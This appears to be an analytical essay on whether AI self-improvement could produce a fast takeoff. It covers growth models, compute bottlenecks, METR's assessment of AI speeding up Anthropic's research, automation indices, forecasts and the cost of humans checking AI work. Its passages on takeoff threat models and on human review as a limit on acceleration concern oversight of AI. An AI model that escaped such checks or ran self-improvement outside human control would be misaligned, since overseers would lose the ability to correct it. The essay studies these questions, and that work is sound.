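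Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but they expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. This estimate relies partly on a survey of just five researchers, whose direct answers imply a speedup of about ten times. They also guess that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching a limit. The low end is somewhat less speculative, because a human brain already seems to learn with far less computation than such an AI would need. Past gains were much smaller: Epoch found about a hundredfold improvement over three years for one older language model, and no clear example of a much bigger gain over any period.

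With these inputs, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Most of this speed-up comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median, software first doubles in about 11 days. The doubling time falls to just under 10 days after eight doublings, then lengthens again because *r* has dropped below 1. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 times at a constant 11 days. So in this median scenario, the feedback loop does almost nothing in the first year beyond keeping the pace up. Three years of progress in one could still be a fast takeoff, since it would start from AI that already matched the company's researchers.

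The simulation makes the 900-fold jump happen all at once, which is a weakness because less capable systems would speed up research earlier and use up some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the boost builds up gradually over five years, and their main conclusion held.

### Computing power for experiments

Ideas for better AI have to be tested, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of researchers rose 900-fold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have 1/900 as much computing power.

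How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. If labour and compute have equal weight, 900 times the labour then raises research input 30-fold, since 30 is the square root of 900. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research input is instead

$$R=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{C}}$$

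where *C* is experiment compute. If *L* and *C* both start at 1, raising *L* to 900 gives an *R* of 1.998, and even infinite labour could not raise it above 2. A fairly technical assumption therefore decides whether full automation gives a company 30 times its present research input or twice.

The best attempt to measure the elasticity is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. An experiment in which a company randomly gave some teams more staff and others more compute would help, but it would be expensive.

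Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario expected compute to be a moderate constraint. They thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work by 40%. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the same cut would slow it by half. But the researchers were asked about losing compute at today's staffing levels. If compute and labour complement each other, compute matters more when labour is abundant, so their answers may understate the constraint.

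AI researchers could also use compute better than human researchers do, by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and wasting fewer runs on bugs. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But many improvements discovered so far help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new algorithm is useful only to the extent that the company has enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, progress at a fixed scale would stop no matter how capable the researchers were.

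Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search among hypotheses, only some of which are productive. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher who always picks the best hypothesis progresses about five times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one in a hundred is productive, the advantage is about ninefold, and it can never exceed tenfold. This limit depends on Luuk's assumption that every test takes equally long whoever chooses it, which is reasonable for growing cells in a laboratory but less so for AI research, where a better algorithm can shorten the test itself. Luuk accepts that the limits on progress are weaker in purely digital fields.

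Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit in the time it takes for an improvement to reach the next system and help with research. In his model, an extra gain in capability can grow by at most a certain factor in each development cycle, however much research labour the company has. If that factor is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain takes almost two years to double. Companies can shorten the cycle by using some of their software gains to train systems faster. When Davidson and Houlden tested this, their probabilities barely changed.

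All these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, which is roughly right for a takeoff of a few months. Over several years it is too pessimistic. *r* below 1 then no longer means that progress fades away, because new chips keep adding AI labour. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips grows at rate $g_C$, software growth settles at

$$g_A=\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_C$$

Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in chips. With an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 16-fold a year, compared with the threefold they assume for recent years. If experiment compute has half the weight, software would improve 3.6-fold a year, a hardly noticeable change from the recent rate. So the weight of experiment compute matters about as much on the slow path as on the fast one.

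According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are of similar size, their combined total will grow at close to the AI rate, which the paper predicts will bring a century of technological progress within a decade. This argument depends on AI labour being a real substitute for human researchers and on a continued supply of chips, but not on runaway self-improvement. Local opposition alone stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

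### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that defenders of the hypothesis need growth that is both extremely fast and sustained over many orders of magnitude. In a model of Bostrom's, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts out very improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He cites a 1960 study that extrapolated world population growth and got an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is about eight billion, and growth has been slowing for decades.

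He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

These examples show that β is greater than zero, which believers in a takeoff already accept, but the question is whether β is greater than λ. Moore's law is a bad example for Thorstad because chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. This high *r* did not produce an explosion because better chips did not themselves do the research that improved the next ones. Drug research supports him better, and AI software could resemble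 it.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer, because no data can settle whether returns will hold up over another ten orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden could only guess at the ceiling on software. But Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Three years of AI progress in one year would require much less sustained growth, and it could still leave society no time to adapt.

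The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a similar objection using data on AI itself, which is more relevant than Thorstad's examples from other fields. They find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Again, though, any positive β would make costs rise, even with an *r* of 2. Rising costs are a strong argument against a takeoff only if they rise faster than AI can add research labour.

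### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles, published an essay in 2017 called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He objected to the idea that intelligence is something a machine could increase without limit. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems, and concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence.

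Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the intelligence explosion, replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that the theorem averages over worlds with no pattern in them, and that our world does have patterns. His example was Laplace's rule, a simple formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. It can estimate almost any bias from the tosses alone, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, because she would notice if heads and tails alternated. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and people have enough to walk on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it.

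Yudkowsky answered the argument about surroundings by saying that evolution had no reason to make children's minds able to develop without other people, since other people were always there. The fact that human minds need a culture doesn't show that every possible mind does. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person, without studying any human games.

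Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. The Go example is weaker, because the program had a perfect simulation of the game and an exact way to tell who had won. AI research has neither, though parts of it, such as making code run faster, come close to having both. Programs that learned Go in much the same way also shared KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, so fast gains in ability don't necessarily bring robustness.

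Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Chollet's most relevant argument was that it still advances at a roughly constant pace, even though the resources going into it grow exponentially. If so, this again suggests that β is large. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, whereas better AI software immediately supplies more AI labour. Still, science is the best example we have of a broad research loop, and it hasn't produced runaway progress.

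### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research and ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research today. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose one more point on the index raises total research effort by a fraction *u*. If *r* is 1, software efficiency eventually rises by about the same fraction. From the past relation between computing power and index scores, they estimate that this adds 6.5*u* points to the index. The loop sustains its own acceleration if it returns more than the point it started with:

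$$6.5\,u>1\quad\Rightarrow\quad u>0.15$$

Each point has to make research at least 15% more productive to lead to another full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI did little for productivity then, and Anthropic's engineers are right that it now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9% on average. At that rate, one extra point leads to only about 0.56 of a further point.

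The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. It also covers only engineers' own work, whereas research needs compute as well. If the true gain in research was twofold, the average gain drops to 4.4% per point. But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, and the loop has already crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any single bottleneck.

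Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more confident that the loop is weak, and estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which his claim corresponds to a total gain in research productivity of between 28% and 64% over the same 16 points. His estimate and theirs therefore differ mostly on whether AI has raised research output by about half or by much more. Naam adds that progress gets harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that no runaway acceleration is visible. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

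A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up software progress. At a strength of 0.56, software would eventually progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in chips, staff and other outside inputs alone. At the strengths Naam suggests, it would progress only 11% to 25% faster. His estimate, if right, therefore counts against even a moderate acceleration.

The lack of a visible runaway is weaker evidence against runaway self-improvement than it seems. Burtsev's threshold number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. He shows that a loop just past the threshold amplifies its gains so slowly that at first nobody could tell it from ordinary progress. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop has crossed the threshold either, since more money and chips can also speed up progress.

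Burtsev also shows that measuring one company can be misleading. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to a further 0.6 units at that company and 0.5 at its rival, which benefits through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither company's own loop is self-sustaining, but the combined loop is, because each unit of progress leads to 1.1 more across the pair. Secrecy would weaken this effect, so a company that stopped publishing might slow the whole field while speeding up relative to its rivals.

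Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of training. If the parts use equal amounts of compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. They call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. AI might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. The loop requires only the skills that produce better algorithms, many of which automatic tests can check, while most of the economy depends on broader skills. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though a narrow system could still discover, for example, a way for models to keep learning while in use, which would quickly make them better at everything else.

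### Weak and strong recursion

People often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". According to METR's note, some use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, some require growth that keeps accelerating, and some require full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and adds, "We are not there yet".

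Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, has proposed two terms to reduce the confusion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. This is common. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. Strong recursion occurs when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball believes has never happened. He sees plenty of weak recursion at AI companies and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Ball doesn't see this as much evidence of strong recursion either, since people probably still do most of the specifying.

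The distinction is useful for deciding who is in control, and Ball wants companies to keep people in charge. He also accepts that weak recursion could make progress faster than anything seen so far. The distinction is less useful for predicting speed, because the growth equation depends on how much research each improvement adds, regardless of who chooses the projects. If people need very little time to set the goals, weak recursion could produce runaway growth. If *r* were below 1 and the stock of chips stayed the same, each doubling would take longer than the last, even with an AI designing its successors entirely alone.

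## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much more research people get done with AI, and most of the data on that belongs to a few companies. For a long time, outsiders relied almost entirely on those companies' statements and surveys of their staff. The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

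### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, and figures on headcount, code and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings at length. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

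METR thought a large speed-up would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and part of AI progress comes from adding computing power. After seeing the data, most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

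The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken Anthropic about two years.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, The Indian Express reports. With released models alone, thezvi concedes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models,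 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are both right, the other causes alone would have sped Anthropic up by about 18%.

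Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Brinsa reports that one of them said staff used to leave some ideas untested because they would take a day or two to program, and that with AI they now test far more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. For now, the loop at Anthropic is what Ball calls weak recursion.

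METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one. This finding matters more for takeoff than the factor of two, because a loop with no bottleneck ahead could keep speeding up. It is also less certain, since METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and METR says it is not confident in its current view.

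### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. So the published scores make a speed-up likely, but they don't establish a doubling. METR's confidence in that figure also rests on evidence that isn't public.

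METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, which sets the starting rate, may also have been unusually slow, making any later rise look bigger. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its recorded pace in those years, the 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

A comparison across all developers also suggests that part of what METR measured is a company catching up with its rivals. Between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by just under 16 points a year, only about 1.1 times the average rate since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because it leaves out unreleased models and the longer period includes the recent one.

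The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, as most such measures do. METR's figure could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Spending is the main rival explanation. Before METR's study, Todd had suggested that a large increase in training compute might have produced the jump at Claude Mythos. METR had figures on training compute and rejects that explanation for the acceleration as a whole. But Anthropic can also spend money on researchers and on computing power for experiments, and Todd estimates that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

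### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and then published a much thinner version. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

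McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from testing the two conclusions that matter most for takeoff: that AI causes most of the acceleration and that no large bottleneck is near.

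Both organisations have interests to declare. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and fast progress appeals to investors. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public description was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from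 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The twofold threshold matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The slow start also matters here, because the policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, whereas METR used the average over 19 months.

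Outsiders may soon have more evidence. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement under which six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

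If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised the output of individual researchers by much more, because progress also depends on things other than labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to work out the labour uplift in three steps. The labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so software must supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.
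2. Better software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace, the uplift has to keep growing, so after several months it must be higher than it was at the start. Cotra settles on about 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

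Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to having each researcher get ten days of work done, at everything from reading to typing, for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team loses time on coordination and waits for its slowest member.

The first two steps fit into two formulas:

$$m=1+\frac{a-1}{s}\qquad\qquad U=m^{1/w}$$

Here *a* is the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress, *s* is the share of past progress that came from software, *m* is the speed-up in software, *w* is labour's weight in research, and *U* is the labour uplift. If *a* is 2, Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 for *m* implies that between half and two thirds of past progress came from software. In the table, *s* and *w* are set to one half, 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, and the speed-ups are the three that METR considers believable.

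| Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in software | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

Given METR's uncertainty, the uplift could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 18, even before the correction for harder ideas. Squaring in the second step widens the range because it turns an error in the speed-up into a much larger error in the uplift.

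That step also assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a case from the discussion of experiment compute, even infinite labour could only double research input, so extra labour alone could not make software improve 2.6 times as fast. If METR's central figure is right, either labour and compute replace each other more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or experiment compute has also grown faster, or AI gets more out of each experiment. METR's result is therefore some evidence, the first so far, against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck.

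The third step is the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software normally triples in quality each year and that returns to research are exactly 1. On those assumptions, with labour at half weight, each extra month's worth of software progress raises the labour needed by about 20%. Two or three extra months would raise the required uplift from 6.8 to roughly Cotra's 10. But a whole year of software progress at 2.6 times the old pace adds 19 extra months, which would raise the required uplift to more than 200. Nobody at Anthropic claims an uplift close to that. The explanation may be that returns to research are better than 1, that much of the acceleration is recent, or that the true speed-up is smaller than METR thinks. The argument's main point, that the uplift must exceed the overall speed-up, is sound, but the figure of 10 depends heavily on assumptions that the public evidence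 can't settle.

### What staff report and what trials find

Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic employees' estimates. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work in October. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that.

The agreement is weak support, since an estimate that could be 2 or 18 would fit almost any answer from staff. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji and gave the question little thought. The polls also concern each person's own tasks, and someone who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait three days for a training run.

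METR has doubted such surveys since at least May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed (METR, 2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter meaning to claims about productivity. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

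Controlled trials are more reliable than impressions, but they lag behind the technology. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them faster. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out. Nobody has run a comparable trial with the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October 2026, and it may be hard to find researchers willing to work without them.

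Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. For example, if code makes up a third of the input to research and other work can partly substitute for it, eight times the code gives $8^{1/3}=2$ times the research. If code makes up half, it gives 2.8 times. The inference assumes that each new line is as valuable as an old one, which is doubtful because AI tends to write long code and people now merge small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

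All of this makes a labour uplift of at least 2 at Anthropic believable. The case for an uplift of 10 rests mostly on working backwards from METR's factor of 2.

### How much of the research AI leads

Another measure is how much of the work AI does, regardless of how much time it saves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades each kind of research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's measured AI research at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

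About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month, so AI is already very active there. How much it contributes is harder to say, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and 26% of the work can be much less than 26% of the value if AI leads the routine parts and people keep the difficult decisions. Still, generous grading can't explain a rise from under 1% in six months unless the grading changed.

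OpenAI's data show that its agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, but employees had already thought of those tasks and written them down.

Choosing what to do and recognising a good result are harder to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested both by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

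There are only two cases, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. The models are also older than those behind METR's findings. But the pattern matches METR's tests of judgement, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also helps explain how AI could double Anthropic's pace without being able to replace its researchers. If people supply the ideas and reject the bad results, agents that are good at engineering can greatly reduce the work of trying each idea. This arrangement is limited by the hours people have to judge results.

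### Forecasts before and after

The speed-up came sooner than most forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers in 2025 found absurdly fast, was slightly too slow on this point. In it, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading company in January 2027, but Cotra's figure for software at Anthropic was already 2.5 to 3 in October 2026.

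The forecasts in the table are about different events, so a later date doesn't always mean a more sceptical forecaster. Christiano gave his forecast in an interview, where he used a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy, as an example of something far beyond present technology. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public, and the table gives its dates as of late July. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that general AI will arrive before 2100, and its dates assume that this happens.

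| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | AI that could build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman programmer; superintelligence | March 2027; end of 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
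| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research; research almost fully automated | mid-2027; plausibly end of 2027 |
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | within a year |

The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart largely because the second question also requires physical skill, such as assembling a complicated model car. *AI 2027* described a single scenario, and its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

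Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data. His dates are cautious compared with a simple curve fit. An S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. But two points are too few to establish the curve's shape, and the last few tasks to be automated may be those that need the most judgement.

Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive. It assumes that better models will keep raising the uplift and that the uplift will keep producing better models. In her formulas, with *s* and *w* at one half, doubling Anthropic's pace takes an uplift of 9 and quadrupling it takes 49. Both numbers would be higher if new ideas became harder to find. If the uplift doubled every four months, roughly as the staff polls suggest, Anthropic's pace would go from double to quadruple in about ten months. Progress at four times the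 old rate would be extraordinary, but still some way from superintelligence within a year. That would require the uplift to grow faster than the polls suggest, or superintelligence to be less than a few years away at the old rate of progress.

A company could also automate its research in 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could still be right about 2050, because their definition covers every mainly non-physical job, including many that no benchmark resembles. But the experts would have to expect automated researchers to take more than twenty years to master the remaining jobs. That is hard to reconcile with METR's failure to find a bottleneck, unless those jobs require something that faster AI research doesn't readily supply.

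## What a lack of robustness would do to takeoff speed

The fourth premise of the robustness objection is that brittle AI can't run the self-improvement loop fast. Brittle AI can still write code and start experiments quickly, so the delay has to come mainly from people checking its work, discarding some of it and repairing the rest.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours. AI can do 90 hours' worth of it 20 times as fast, and people must do the other 10 hours themselves. The project then takes 14.5 hours, 4.5 for the AI and 10 for people, which is a speed-up of 6.9. If people also have to check the AI's part, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing it themselves, that adds 22.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.7. If checking takes a twentieth as long, it adds only 4.5 hours and the speed-up is 5.3.

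Brittleness also means that some attempts fail and the AI has to start again. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people, checking takes a fraction *c* of the time people would need to do the work, and a share *a* of attempts are good, the speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+\dfrac{f}{a}\left(\dfrac{1}{k}+c\right)}$$

| Time to check, compared with doing the work | Speed-up if every attempt is good | Speed-up if half are good |
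|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| A twentieth | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| A quarter | 2.7 | 1.6 |

An AI that fails half the time loses about a quarter of its speed-up if checking its work takes no time, and more than 40% if checking takes a quarter of the time. A faster AI can't make up for the time spent checking. Even if it did the whole project instantly and never failed, people who spent a quarter of the original time on checking would finish only four times as fast.

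This is the strongest argument for the fourth premise. In the growth equation for self-improvement, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research labour. But if people must check a fixed fraction *c* of the work, labour levels off at 1/*c* times what they could do alone, and self-improvement stops accelerating even if returns to research are high. For it to keep accelerating, the human time spent on each hour's worth of AI work has to fall about as fast as the amount of AI work grows. With the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume, people could spend at most four seconds on each hour's worth of work.

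Checking takes people less time if a program does it, or if they check only the doubtful parts. An agent that could reliably flag the fifth of its work most likely to contain errors would cut the 22.5 hours of checking to 4.5. The poor discrimination Princeton found on open-ended tasks therefore matters, because people who don't know where the errors are must check everything or risk missing some.

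Brittleness could also delay the acceleration but make it much more sudden, because time spent checking an AI's work can hide how capable the AI has become. For example, an AI might do 99 hours of a 100-hour project a thousand times as fast as a person. If checking that work takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do it, the whole project goes only 3.9 times as fast. If the AI then becomes reliable enough that nobody needs to check it, the speed-up jumps to 91 times, at least until experiments or computing power hold it back.

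### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can hand most of their checking to Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests whether every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is completely literal, unlike AI models, which are fuzzy and statistical. A model can write a thousand bad proofs and the kernel will reject them all, though this takes some computing time.

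In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten math problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), they came with a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. The model that found the solutions then translated the arguments into Lean.

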